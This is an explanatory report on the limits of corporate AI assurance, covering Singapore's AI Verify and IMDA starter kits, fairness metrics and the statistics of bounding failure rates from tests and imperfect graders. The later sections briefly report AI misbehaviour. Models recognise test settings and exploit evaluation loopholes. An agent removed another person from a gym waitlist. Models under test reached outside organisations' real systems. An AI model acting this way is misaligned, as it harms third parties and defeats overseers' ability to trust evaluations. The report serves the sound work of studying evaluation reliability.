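# Limits of what a corporate AI assurance framework can guarantee: residual risk, bias and legal compliance

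## What does a corporate AI assurance framework check, and what does it decline to promise?

AI assurance means gathering and presenting evidence that justifies a stated degree of confidence in a claim about an AI system. The claim can be broad ("this system treats men and women alike") or narrow ("this system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input"). The term began in accounting and was later adopted in cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into three parts: measuring how a system functions, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the result to the people who have to decide whether to trust it.

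Companies that build or use AI can assess their own systems with an assurance framework, a fixed set of principles, tests and checks. Such a framework typically combines technical tests, which measure a system's behaviour on chosen inputs, with process checks, which establish from documents that somebody carried out a step in building or managing the system. Singapore's AI Verify, a widely known framework of this type, launched in 2022 with a warning that a system tested with it may still carry risks and biases.

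In this report, the developer is the organisation that builds a system or supplies it under its own name (the "provider" in EU law). The owner is the organisation that decides to use the system and runs it (the "deployer" in EU law). One company may be both. A regulator is a public body that makes, interprets or enforces the rules a system must meet. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. The UK government distinguishes a bias audit, which looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, from a compliance audit, which reviews adherence to internal policies and external rules. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a named standard. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a company shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A company that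 has worked through AI Verify on its own system has done something close to an internal audit, but it has not obtained certification or completed a conformity assessment.

### Who made AI Verify, and how an item works

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Personal Data Protection Commission developed AI Verify. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Communications and Information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in May 2022. According to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), this first version was a pilot with just enough features for early users to try and comment on. Ten companies had already tested it or given feedback, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. The developers released the framework and toolkit as open source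 in June 2023, and the AI Verify Foundation now publishes the framework with IMDA.

Companies download the toolkit and run it in their own computing environment, where their models and test data stay. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, stresses that companies therefore keep full control of both. This is commercially useful because a bank, for example, can test a lending model without showing it to anyone else, but it also means that nobody outside the bank has to observe the test.

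The pilot covered eight principles and the current version covers eleven: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and one on inclusive growth and social and environmental well-being. For a conventional prediction model, the framework includes technical tests only for explainability, robustness and fairness. Anything the company reports about such a model's safety or security therefore rests on process checks, which rely on documents.

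Each item in the checklist, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), lists an outcome the company wants to achieve, a process that should lead to it, and the evidence (a document or test result) that would prove the company followed the process. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and explains its answer if necessary. In one fairness item, for example, the outcome is a definition of sensitive features (characteristics such as gender or race) that fits both the law and the company's values. The process is to identify those features and, for each, which groups have an advantage and which do not. The evidence is an internal document that lists them, so a "yes" means that this document exists.

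### One system, from the checklist to the report

Take an invented case. A retailer buys a model from a software firm to rank job applicants; the model scores each application and passes the top scorers to a recruiter. The software firm is the developer and the retailer is the owner. The retailer decides to run AI Verify before it switches the model on. A few of the items it would meet look like this:

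| Principle | What the retailer does | What it keeps as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tells applicants which factors led to a decision, and that software made it wholly or partly | Letters or messages to applicants |
| Safety | Records the residual risk (the risk that remains after all chosen measures) and why it tolerates that risk | Internal document |
| Fairness | Names the sensitive features | Internal document |
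| Fairness | Chooses a fairness metric and measures the gap between groups | Procedure manual, test results |
| Fairness | Consults affected groups, where feasible, on the right definition of fairness | Correspondence |
| Human oversight | Has the model reviewed by people who neither train nor deploy it | Log or register |

The fairness items involve the most judgement. The retailer can use the references in the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which include Singapore's Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices and the UK Equality Act, to choose its sensitive features. It then picks a fairness metric, a formula that turns one definition of equal treatment of groups into a number. The framework lists ten for models that sort people into classes and includes a decision tree for choosing among them. Suppose the retailer treats "put forward to the recruiter" as one class and "held back"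 as the other, and picks true positive rate parity. Among the applicants marked as suitable in the test data, the toolkit calculates the share of men and the share of women the model put forward, then subtracts one share from the other. If the model put forward 80% of the suitable men and 76% of the suitable women, the gap is 0.04.

The framework does not include a standard for judging whether 0.04 is small enough, and a different metric from the same list might make the same model look better or worse. For other fairness items, the retailer checks whether each group is fairly represented in the training data, checks whether an individual's result would change if a sensitive attribute changed, and sets up monitoring for after launch.

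The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a 71-page sample made for an invented company's credit-risk model, gives a good idea of what the retailer would end up with. Its summary page records that all three technical tests ran successfully, and that the answers to the 85 process checks were 32 "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable".

None of those figures is a grade. A technical test counts as successfully run once the software has finished, whatever the result. In the sample, the robustness test is one of the three successes, although the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the test altered the input data. Page 12 shows this fall, with a note that the model may not be robust and some suggestions for improving it. A "no" answer does not stop the report either. One step the invented company had not fully carried out was identifying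 its residual risk and assessing its own tolerance for it. It also left an explainability step undone without giving a reason, and the report records both.

For its fairness test, the sample company chose two metrics and compared results by gender. On one metric, the false discovery rate, the gap between the two gender groups was 0.04 for one predicted class and 0.01 for the other. The accompanying advice calls for no further action if the gap is "considered negligible and acceptable by the Company". The test did not cover age or race, although a chart seven pages earlier includes both, along with gender, in its ranking of the model's eight inputs by influence. Nothing in the text points out this omission, so readers have to notice it themselves by comparing the two charts.

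A business partner would also need some knowledge of statistics, or help, to interpret other parts of the sample. An annex reports accuracy of 50% and 26% on two datasets, then states that performance on them is the same. The glossary of fairness metrics swaps the definitions of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. In the robustness test, one of the altered loan applicants has an unrealistic gender value of about 233,600, and a note says the attack method was made for images and is "not well-tested" on tables of data. The sample is a mock-up from 2023, and later versions may well have fixed all of these problems.

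A reader of the retailer's report would see the model's name and purpose, the test scores, and each process check with its answer and the retailer's explanation, but not the documents behind a "yes". The test data would appear only as a file name, so the reader could not tell whether the applicants in it resembled the people now applying, or who had decided which of them were "suitable". The report would also not cover what the model did after the report's date.

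### The three disclaimers

In its launch release, the Ministry of Communications and Information lists three limits on what AI Verify does, each of which rules out something a reader might otherwise assume.

AI Verify's makers chose not to define ethical standards, so the framework has no threshold for deciding whether the retailer's gap of 0.04 is too much inequality. Businesses "determine their own benchmarks", according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*.

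The toolkit tests only what a system's developer or owner claims about its approach, use and performance. If a retailer claims that its hiring model treats men and women alike on one metric, the assessment can support or undercut that claim. It doesn't cover whether the model is a good way to choose shop staff unless the retailer also claims that and offers a way to test it.

Finally, it does not guarantee that a tested system "will be free from risks or biases or is completely safe".

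The caution in that last sentence appears to extend beyond the pilot, although the release applies it to "this Pilot Framework". The 2025 edition of the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, published long after the pilot, states in its safety chapter that all systems "will have some level of residual risk", and it describes safety as reducing risk to a tolerable level. The makers never claimed that a better toolkit would one day eliminate risk.

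In 2022 IMDA expected that companies using AI Verify would together develop benchmarks for acceptable levels of adherence to each principle, for each industry and use, but progress since then has been partial.

### Generative AI and the Starter Kit

The first versions of AI Verify suited models that classify or predict. On 29 May 2025 IMDA released an edition that also covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It kept the structure of outcomes, processes and evidence, and added items on labelling AI-generated content, tracing where content came from, and preventing output that breaks the law. Companies can also run technical tests on generative systems with Project Moonshot, an open-source tool for benchmarking (scoring a system on a standard set of questions) and red-teaming (attacking it to find weaknesses). The checklist on the AI Verify Foundation's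 *AI Verify Testing Framework* web page now has 106 checks, including 17 on safety and one on explainability.

A checklist item that tells a company to "carry out regular tests" leaves open how. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) fills in part of that. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after a pilot in which over 30 companies tested real applications and a consultation that drew comments from more than 60. The kit is voluntary. It concerns applications built on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots), and mainly the testing that comes just before launch. It covers five risks:

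- hallucination and inaccuracy, where the application produces false or invented statements
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal text
- data leakage, where the application gives away sensitive information
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, meaning inputs written to override its safety measures

The company first identifies which of these risks matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the application as a closed box, judging only the output, and examines parts such as input filters if the output is unsatisfactory. Finally, it assesses the results against its own thresholds and decides what to fix.

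Suppose the retailer replaces its ranking model with a language model that reads CVs and writes recommendations. Under the kit, it would have to design and run its own parity test, which compares recommendations across groups, and its own perturbation test, which changes a selected attribute in a CV and checks whether the recommendation changes too. Four years after the launch, IMDA lists ready-made public benchmarks, or plans to build them, for several of the other risks. It lists none for bias in decision making because, it says, each use has its own definition of fairness and of an acceptable outcome. IMDA also rejects a single baseline for all applications, since a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a customer enquiry service, and says that "each organisation must determine its own safety threshold or baseline."

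In October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026), the launch followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways, and the tests also cover the tools an agent uses and the data it accesses. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step method that begins with identifying risks and designing tests. On the same day, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for outside testing firms. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported on the whole package, and its headline could apply to AI assurance generally.

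### Two other frameworks

American and British frameworks come with similar reservations. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026), written for public-sector project teams, are both guides to managing risk. Unlike AI Verify, neither supplies technical tests that run on the model. Teams using the British toolkit answer questions about possible harms, score each risk for likelihood and impact, and compare it with the amount of risk their department has agreed to take. NIST's companion playbook describes a similar calculation and also leaves the organisation to set its own risk tolerance. NIST warns that AI systems may perform in unexpected ways once in use, and that the law does not apply bias tests uniformly. It is also revising the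 framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so companies that follow version 1.0 are using a text that is about to change. The UK government calls its toolkit a starting point and its list of questions incomplete, and admits that teams have little historical data from which to estimate how likely a risk is. It adds that AI systems change during their lifetime, so there is no "final version" to validate against, a limit that applies to every framework here.

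### From a completed assessment to a guarantee

Suppose the retailer now answers "yes" to every item that applies, supports each answer with honest documents, and keeps all its test scores within its own limits. It still could not guarantee that the ranking model is free of risk or bias.

Part of the reason is that a technical test only samples a model's behaviour. The toolkit ran the model on one set of applications, but next spring's applicants may come from another town or may have had a chatbot write their forms. IMDA expects such surprises. One robustness item in the *AI Verify Testing Framework* has companies evaluate systems in real conditions to reveal "issues that might not surface in controlled and optimized testing environments". Statistics can help determine how much a finite set of tests establishes, but no such set covers every applicant the model will assess.

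Process checks have a different weakness. They show that work was done, but not that it achieved its purpose. Training and attendance records can be offered as evidence that staff are competent in data governance, but they only prove that staff attended. Similarly, correspondence can prove that the retailer consulted disabled applicants about what fairness means, even if the model did not change as a result. I think such evidence still has some value, because a process check can reveal that nobody has the authority to switch a system off before an incident makes that necessary.

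A model can score well on every test even if the company has no plan for a failure, and only a process check would reveal that the plan is missing.

The company also sets the pass mark. Under the framework, the system owner, product manager, risk team and others in similar roles decide whether a generative system's test scores are acceptable. There is a decent argument for this, since they know what the system is for and an outsider may not. The drawback is that two retailers with the same gap of 0.04 can reach opposite conclusions and both report a completed assessment. A reader comparing them has to use the numbers rather than the conclusions.

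Finally, legislators write the law, and regulators and courts decide what it means for a particular system, so a gap that the retailer finds acceptable may still be unlawful. NIST notes that some techniques for removing bias rely on demographic information and could themselves conflict with legal bans on intentional discrimination. On the last page of the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, IMDA states that the contents are not intended as "an authoritative statement of the law" or as a substitute for legal advice, and it disclaims liability for any loss from relying on them.

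## What can a finite set of tests show about a system in use?

Suppose the retailer goes ahead with its CV-reading language model. It tests the model on 1,000 applications, checks every recommendation for invented qualifications, and finds none. That is decent evidence that the model rarely invents them, and we can use probability theory to quantify how rarely.

### What 1,000 clean tests show

Call the model's true failure rate p, and assume for now that the tests are independent and that the checker notices every failure. One test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, so n tests all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that probability to 5%:

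(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the retailer receives 200,000 applications a year, up to 600 recommendations could include an invented qualification. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty sets of 1,000 tests would produce no failures. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.3% also depends on what the retailer knew about the model beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

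| Clean tests | Failure rate may be as high as | Failures in 200,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.2 |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold requires ten times as many tests, so supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million tests with no failures. If one of n tests fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

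*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact form of the rule, n = log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), where n is the number of consecutive clean trials needed and ε is the rate a tester wants to stay below. For 1%, this gives 299 trials. An event with a true rate of 0.5% passes that test about 22% of the time. That pass is correct, because 0.5% is below 1%, but it does not prove that the event never happens.

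Testers can also easily understate an error rate by counting tests that could not have revealed the error. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a check that wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged test items, and reports an error rate of at most 1.8%, using a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n. An earlier version reported 1.4% because it also counted 62 undamaged items, which could not have been wrongly accepted. An outside reviewer found the mistake. The retailer would make the same mistake if it counted applications too short to prompt the model to embellish.

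Singapore's own guidance has an error of this sort. IMDA's Starter Kit states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, but it takes about 92,000. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing even one failure, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI, printed in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

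### When the grader makes mistakes

Comparing 1,000 recommendations with 1,000 CVs is slow, so companies often use an automated grader, commonly a second language model. Graders miss some failures and flag some good answers.

Suppose the retailer's grader catches 80% of true failures and wrongly flags 2% of good recommendations, and that it flags 3% of everything it reads. If θ is the true failure rate, the flagged share is 0.80θ + 0.02(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.03 and solving gives

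θ = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. In 10,000 recommendations, the grader would raise 300 flags. Only about 103 of them would be real failures, and it would miss another 26.

Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates and adds that it makes sense only if the grader is more likely to flag a failure than a good answer.

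The correction needs the grader's two rates, and nobody knows those exactly. The retailer has to estimate them by having people label some answers and comparing the labels with the grader's verdicts. With 3% of answers flagged, small changes in the two rates move the estimated failure rate a long way:

| | Wrongly flags 1% of good answers | Wrongly flags 2% | Wrongly flags 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of failures | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
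| Catches 80% of failures | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Catches 90% of failures | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0% |

The false alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate here because good answers vastly outnumber failures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Write f for the flagged share of n answers, a for the catch rate (estimated from m₁ known failures) and b for the false alarm rate (estimated from m₀ known good answers). The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

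[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a − b)²

Suppose people labelled 500 good answers, of which the grader flagged 10, and 100 failures, of which it caught 80. With 10,000 graded recommendations, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from zero to nearly 3%. If the retailer knew both of the grader's rates exactly, the interval would run from about 0.9% to 1.7%. Over 90% of the total inside the brackets comes from the middle term, so the retailer would gain more from labelling more good answers than from grading another 10,000 recommendations. Known failures are harder to collect, though. At a true rate of 1.3%, people would have to read about 7,800 recommendations to find 100 of them. The retailer could write fake failures instead, but those might be easier for the grader to detect than real ones.

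Dividing by (a − b)² makes the variance larger when the grader is weak. Halving the difference between the two rates quadruples the variance, which is one reason *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) repeats the epidemiologists' warning against applying the correction indiscriminately.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses test results carefully. The researchers used an automated classifier to judge whether pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers were similar. In a labelled sample, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers carried the uncertainty in both figures through to their results by resampling 10,000 times. That uncertainty matters because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers still had to assume that the classifier's error rates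 held across all 65,704 pairs, including a type of pair missing from the labelled sample, and they call that assumption plausible but untested.

A formula for bounding the failure rate is reliable only if the grader detects failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the agent's automated gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A company that applied the 3/n rule to those 100 passes would have claimed a failure rate below 3%.

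Part of the cause was that the grading model could score only three qualities (intent, brand voice and personalisation). It often described problems in writing, but it filed nearly all the mishandled confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The conversations were computer-generated and the study covers one company's product, so the 22% figure cannot be generalised to other graders. The study does show why a company should check every step between the grader's verdict and the final pass or fail.

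If a company has a trustworthy estimate of the catch rate, it can divide the bound for a clean run by that rate. With a grader that catches 80% of failures, 1,000 clean verdicts support a failure rate of at most 3/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.375%. That is up to 750 failures in 200,000 uses, compared with 600 without the adjustment.

### When real inputs differ from test inputs

The 3/n bound assumes that the retailer drew its test applications at random from the same pool as the applications the model will process later. This is the assumption most likely to fail, and increasing n does not fix it.

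Suppose the model invents qualifications in 5% of scanned CVs but in only 0.01% of others, and that scanned CVs made up 1% of the test data. The overall failure rate in testing is then about 0.06%, and a run of 1,000 tests would find no failures more than half the time. Next spring the retailer recruits through a job centre that scans every CV, and scanned CVs rise to 20% of applications. Although the model has not changed, the failure rate rises to about 1%, or roughly 2,000 failures in 200,000 applications, which is more than three times the bound.

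Real failures do cluster in this way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems by changing names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of one small model, gpt-oss-20b, were on variants where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Two other small models had similar weak spots on other problems. A test set that left out 2/7 would have missed most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this problem, however many questions it contained. Clustering also makes tests less independent, so 1,000 tests made by rewording 50 applications may provide little more evidence than the original 50.

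Model updates raise a different problem, because the 1,000 clean results apply only to the version the retailer tested. If the developer replaces the underlying model, strictly speaking n goes back to zero. Old results may still be informative if the change was small, but somebody has to argue that it was. For this reason, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, makes continued assurance depend on retesting. It also notes that small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in output, that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, and that nobody can test every condition.

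Adversaries choose inputs to make a system fail, so a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is very weak evidence of how it will perform against them. A flaw that affects one in a million ordinary applications is nearly harmless until an applicant finds the wording that triggers it and posts it online for anyone to use. Testers therefore also use red teaming, for which IMDA's listed measures include the number of attempts an attacker needs to get an unsafe response from the system.

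Small risks add up when an agent acts over many steps. If tests rule out only failure rates above 0.3% per step, a 50-step task could still go wrong up to 14% of the time (1 − 0.997^50), assuming that the steps fail independently and the agent never corrects itself. Testing only the end result can miss failures along the way. Chee reports that an agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a booking could have counted that as a success. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's new kit for agents has testers examine what an agent does throughout a task.

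Testing also relies on the assumption that a test cannot affect anyone outside the test environment. In 2026 several leading AI companies disclosed that models under test had reached the real systems of outside organisations, so the assumption had failed in those tests.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a news summary of a report by more than 100 experts, quotes their finding that it has become "more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment". The experts add that models exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

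Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly on those, but behaves as usual on the rest. Only the unrecognised tests give information about ordinary use, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If the model recognises 90% of them, 1,000 tests passed without a failure give only as much information as 100, and the failure rate in use may be as high as 3%. If it recognises every test, the retailer learns nothing about its behaviour in use, however many tests it passes. A company that buys a model usually has no good estimate of r, but it can reduce r by testing with realistic inputs, such as real old applications with their spelling mistakes left in, instead of neat invented ones.

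I would worry less about test recognition in a CV summariser than in a model with an incentive to hide its behaviour, such as one trained with rewards for passing tests, though the arithmetic is the same for both.

Recognition is only one reason why benchmark scores might be a poor guide to behaviour in use. Few studies compare the two directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-perfect scores on a maths benchmark fell when researchers varied the details of the same problems. In their own experiments, models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. On one problem, where each model's answer was the majority of 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.0614%. On a test of 1,000 such questions, both models would get a perfect score about 42% of the time. Benchmark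 scores can therefore be much less useful for comparing very good models than for telling good models from bad ones.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more tests than putting an upper limit on it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value (one standard error) takes ten million runs, whereas 300,000 runs without a failure would support the claim that the rate is no higher than that. Researchers have had some success in reducing the number of tests needed.

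Kim and colleagues' own shortcut uses clustering. Their method starts with random inputs, identifies which ones tend to cause failures, and tests those more often. It then corrects for the oversampling, so if a type of input makes up one in 1,000 real cases but half of the tests, each failure on it counts for only 1/500. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. The method depends on knowing how often each type of input occurs in use, which is easy for maths problems built from a template but hard for job applications. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem in which they saw too few failures to work with.

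*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts from the training that made the failure rare. Its main example is a small open model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (trained further) to write code that compares secret passwords safely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand runs typically produce no failures, either before or after the fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether the fine-tuning helped.

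ALE works in three steps:

1. It measures how fine-tuning changed the probability of each next word, then reverses that change, going back past the original model until the failure becomes common.
2. It finds a setting at which failures are frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate still changes in a roughly straight line.
3. It counts failures there (124 in 1,024 runs in the example), estimates the slope of the line from the word probabilities in those failures, and follows the line back to the finished model. It can also reweight the same failures by how likely the finished model would have been to produce them.

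Of 41 such estimates checked against direct measurements, 37 were within a factor of three. The method estimated failure rates of around one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled runs. For the retailer, that rate would mean two failures in 200,000 uses. Allowing for a factor of three either way, the range would be about one to six failures, which is much more useful to know than "at most 600".

The retailer probably couldn't run ALE, because it requires the model from before and after fine-tuning, with full access to the word probabilities of both. A developer has that access, but a customer usually doesn't. ALE also estimates a failure the tester has already specified, on prompts the tester has chosen, so it can't discover an unexpected kind of failure or predict what happens when the applicants change.

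Developers could use such methods more in what they publish. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study that found no instances of one kind of cheating in 2,800 runs, and an OpenAI report on GPT-6 Astra that puts one type of misbehaviour at 0.0%. They write that "zero is not a rate". By the 3/n rule, 2,800 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.11%.

### What companies managed in Singapore's pilot

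Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from about ten industries, and their applications included a hospital tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and an assistant for investigating money laundering. Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, and twelve kept a person in the loop. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

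Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, according to the AI Verify Foundation, because choosing what to test and how had taken up much of their time. Two firms ran tens of thousands or even hundreds of thousands. Even if 300 cases had all passed, with a perfect grader and realistic inputs, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for drafting emails to wealthy clients if a manager reads them first, but it sounds high for summarising medical reports.

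Finding realistic test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content, because no public benchmark covers a particular company's documents and customers. Many generated artificial data instead, which makes large tests possible but makes the results depend on how well the testers imagined the users. Three applications gave inconsistent answers to the same input, which made results hard to repeat.

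Human reviewers and language models were the most common graders, each used for 13 or 14 of the applications. Most testers who used a language model had people check its verdicts extensively. The foundation concluded that testing by humans alone will not scale, but that human experts are still needed at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. It illustrates the need for experts with a colonoscopy report. A standard quality score for summaries may give equal weight to every fact in the report, but a summary with the wrong number of polyps is useless even if the rest is perfect.

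The pilot can't show whether test results predict behaviour in use, because IMDA and the foundation asked how participants had designed and run their tests but did not ask to see the results. In the programme that succeeded it, results also remain confidential to the tester and the company unless they choose to share them, according to IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). Confidentiality probably persuaded more companies to take part, but it prevents outsiders from making the comparison the field most needs, between test scores and what the applications did later.

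### How the Starter Kit handles pass marks

The Starter Kit lets each company choose its own thresholds, but IMDA tells companies to set them before testing so that they don't change them after seeing the results.

IMDA recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harms. An application that might produce illegal content or dangerous advice about self-harm, for example, should be allowed no failures on the benchmark. If a law or sector rule sets a threshold, the company must meet it. For everything else, IMDA suggests that the application should do at least as well as the people who did the job before, similar products, the model it is built on, or its own previous version. If none of these comparisons is available, a company can run a quick sample test and base a threshold on the results.

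IMDA describes Litmus, a Singapore government service that tests chatbots with 1,600 prompts and has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could therefore pass after giving 80 unsafe responses. These failures are less worrying than they would be in ordinary use, because the prompts are meant to provoke bad answers and most real users won't try to. Even one failure on the most serious topics calls for investigation, whatever the overall score.

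IMDA warns companies against relying on a passing score alone. An application that is 99% accurate may pass even though the other 1% of its answers are dangerous, so someone has to read the failures and break down the scores by topic, type of harm or demographic group. The company should tighten the threshold if the failures are worse than expected, and may relax it if they are minor or other safeguards catch them, as long as it documents the evidence. IMDA also recommends repeating tests, reporting confidence intervals and checking whether a surprisingly low score comes from a grading error.

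This advice is sensible but has some gaps. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the 3/n rule, an application that passes a hard gate with no failures on 200 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5%, and with 30 prompts the limit is about 10%. IMDA acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce forbidden content in rare cases, but gives no figure for how rare. The company also cannot tell whether a new version is safer than an old one if both have zero failures on 200 prompts.

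If a company retests an application until it passes, as IMDA recommends for hard gates, the application may pass by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the company's repairs do nothing. Each test with 200 new prompts has about a 13% chance of producing no failures, and the chance of at least one such result in five attempts is just over half. Reusing the same prompts creates a different problem, because the developer may have fixed the application's responses to only those prompts. The company can address these problems by keeping some unseen prompts for one final test and reporting every attempt, including the failed ones.

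For applications already in use, IMDA calls for continuous monitoring and describes three occasions for retesting. At scheduled reviews, a small selection of the original tests may be enough. User complaints may reveal topics the tests left out, which the company should then add. After a significant change, such as a new underlying model or new instructions to it, the company should repeat the original tests to see whether anything got worse. Repeating them is a good way to find new faults on the same inputs, but the company must add tests to cover kinds of applicant that the original set didn't include.

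### When testing is enough

Tests are still useful for finding faults and comparing systems. A single invented qualification proves that a model can invent them, and even small tests find common faults. If a fault affects 5% of applications, a test with 100 of them will reveal it more than 99% of the time. A retailer choosing between a model that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 10% will usually see the difference within a few hundred cases, though the ranking could change if its applicants change.

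More testing also tightens the bound, sometimes enough to meet the retailer's needs. The retailer might tolerate one invented qualification in 200 recommendations, because a recruiter reads each CV and can correct the mistake. About 600 tests with no invented qualifications would then support that limit, provided that the test applications resemble the real ones, the grader is reliable and the model stays the same. The retailer has to judge what error rate it can tolerate, since testing can't determine that. It would also need a separate count for any small group of applicants it cares about.

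After launch, the retailer can get even better evidence by having people check a random sample of real recommendations. If 3,000 checks find no failures, the bound on the failure rate falls to 0.1%. The sample also uses real inputs, so the retailer doesn't have to wonder whether they are realistic, at least for the period the sample covers. However, any failures the checks find will already have affected real applicants.

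If a company can tolerate only one failure in a million, testing the model from the outside will rarely be enough, and it makes more sense to change the system to rely less on the model. In Singapore's pilot, the firm testing Changi General Hospital's application graded the final recommendations and also compared the facts the model had extracted with facts verified by an expert. It also put the extracted facts through the fixed decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what they implied. A decision tree has a limited number of branches, so unlike a language model, it can be tested completely.

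## Why can a bias test not show that a system is free of bias?

The retailer can count invented qualifications by checking recommendations one at a time, but it can seldom detect bias this way. A rejection looks the same whether or not the model scored the applicant lower for being a woman, so the retailer has to compare groups to find the pattern. It must first decide which groups to compare, what to compare between them, and what to treat as the right answer for each applicant. Each decision leaves some kinds of bias untested.

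### What to compare

Return to the ranking model, which puts some applicants forward to a recruiter and holds the others back. Suppose the retailer knows which applicants in its test data were suitable. It can sort them into four boxes: suitable applicants whom the model put forward (true positives, TP) or held back (false negatives, FN), and unsuitable ones whom it put forward (false positives, FP) or held back (true negatives, TN). Most fairness metrics compare a fraction of these counts between groups:

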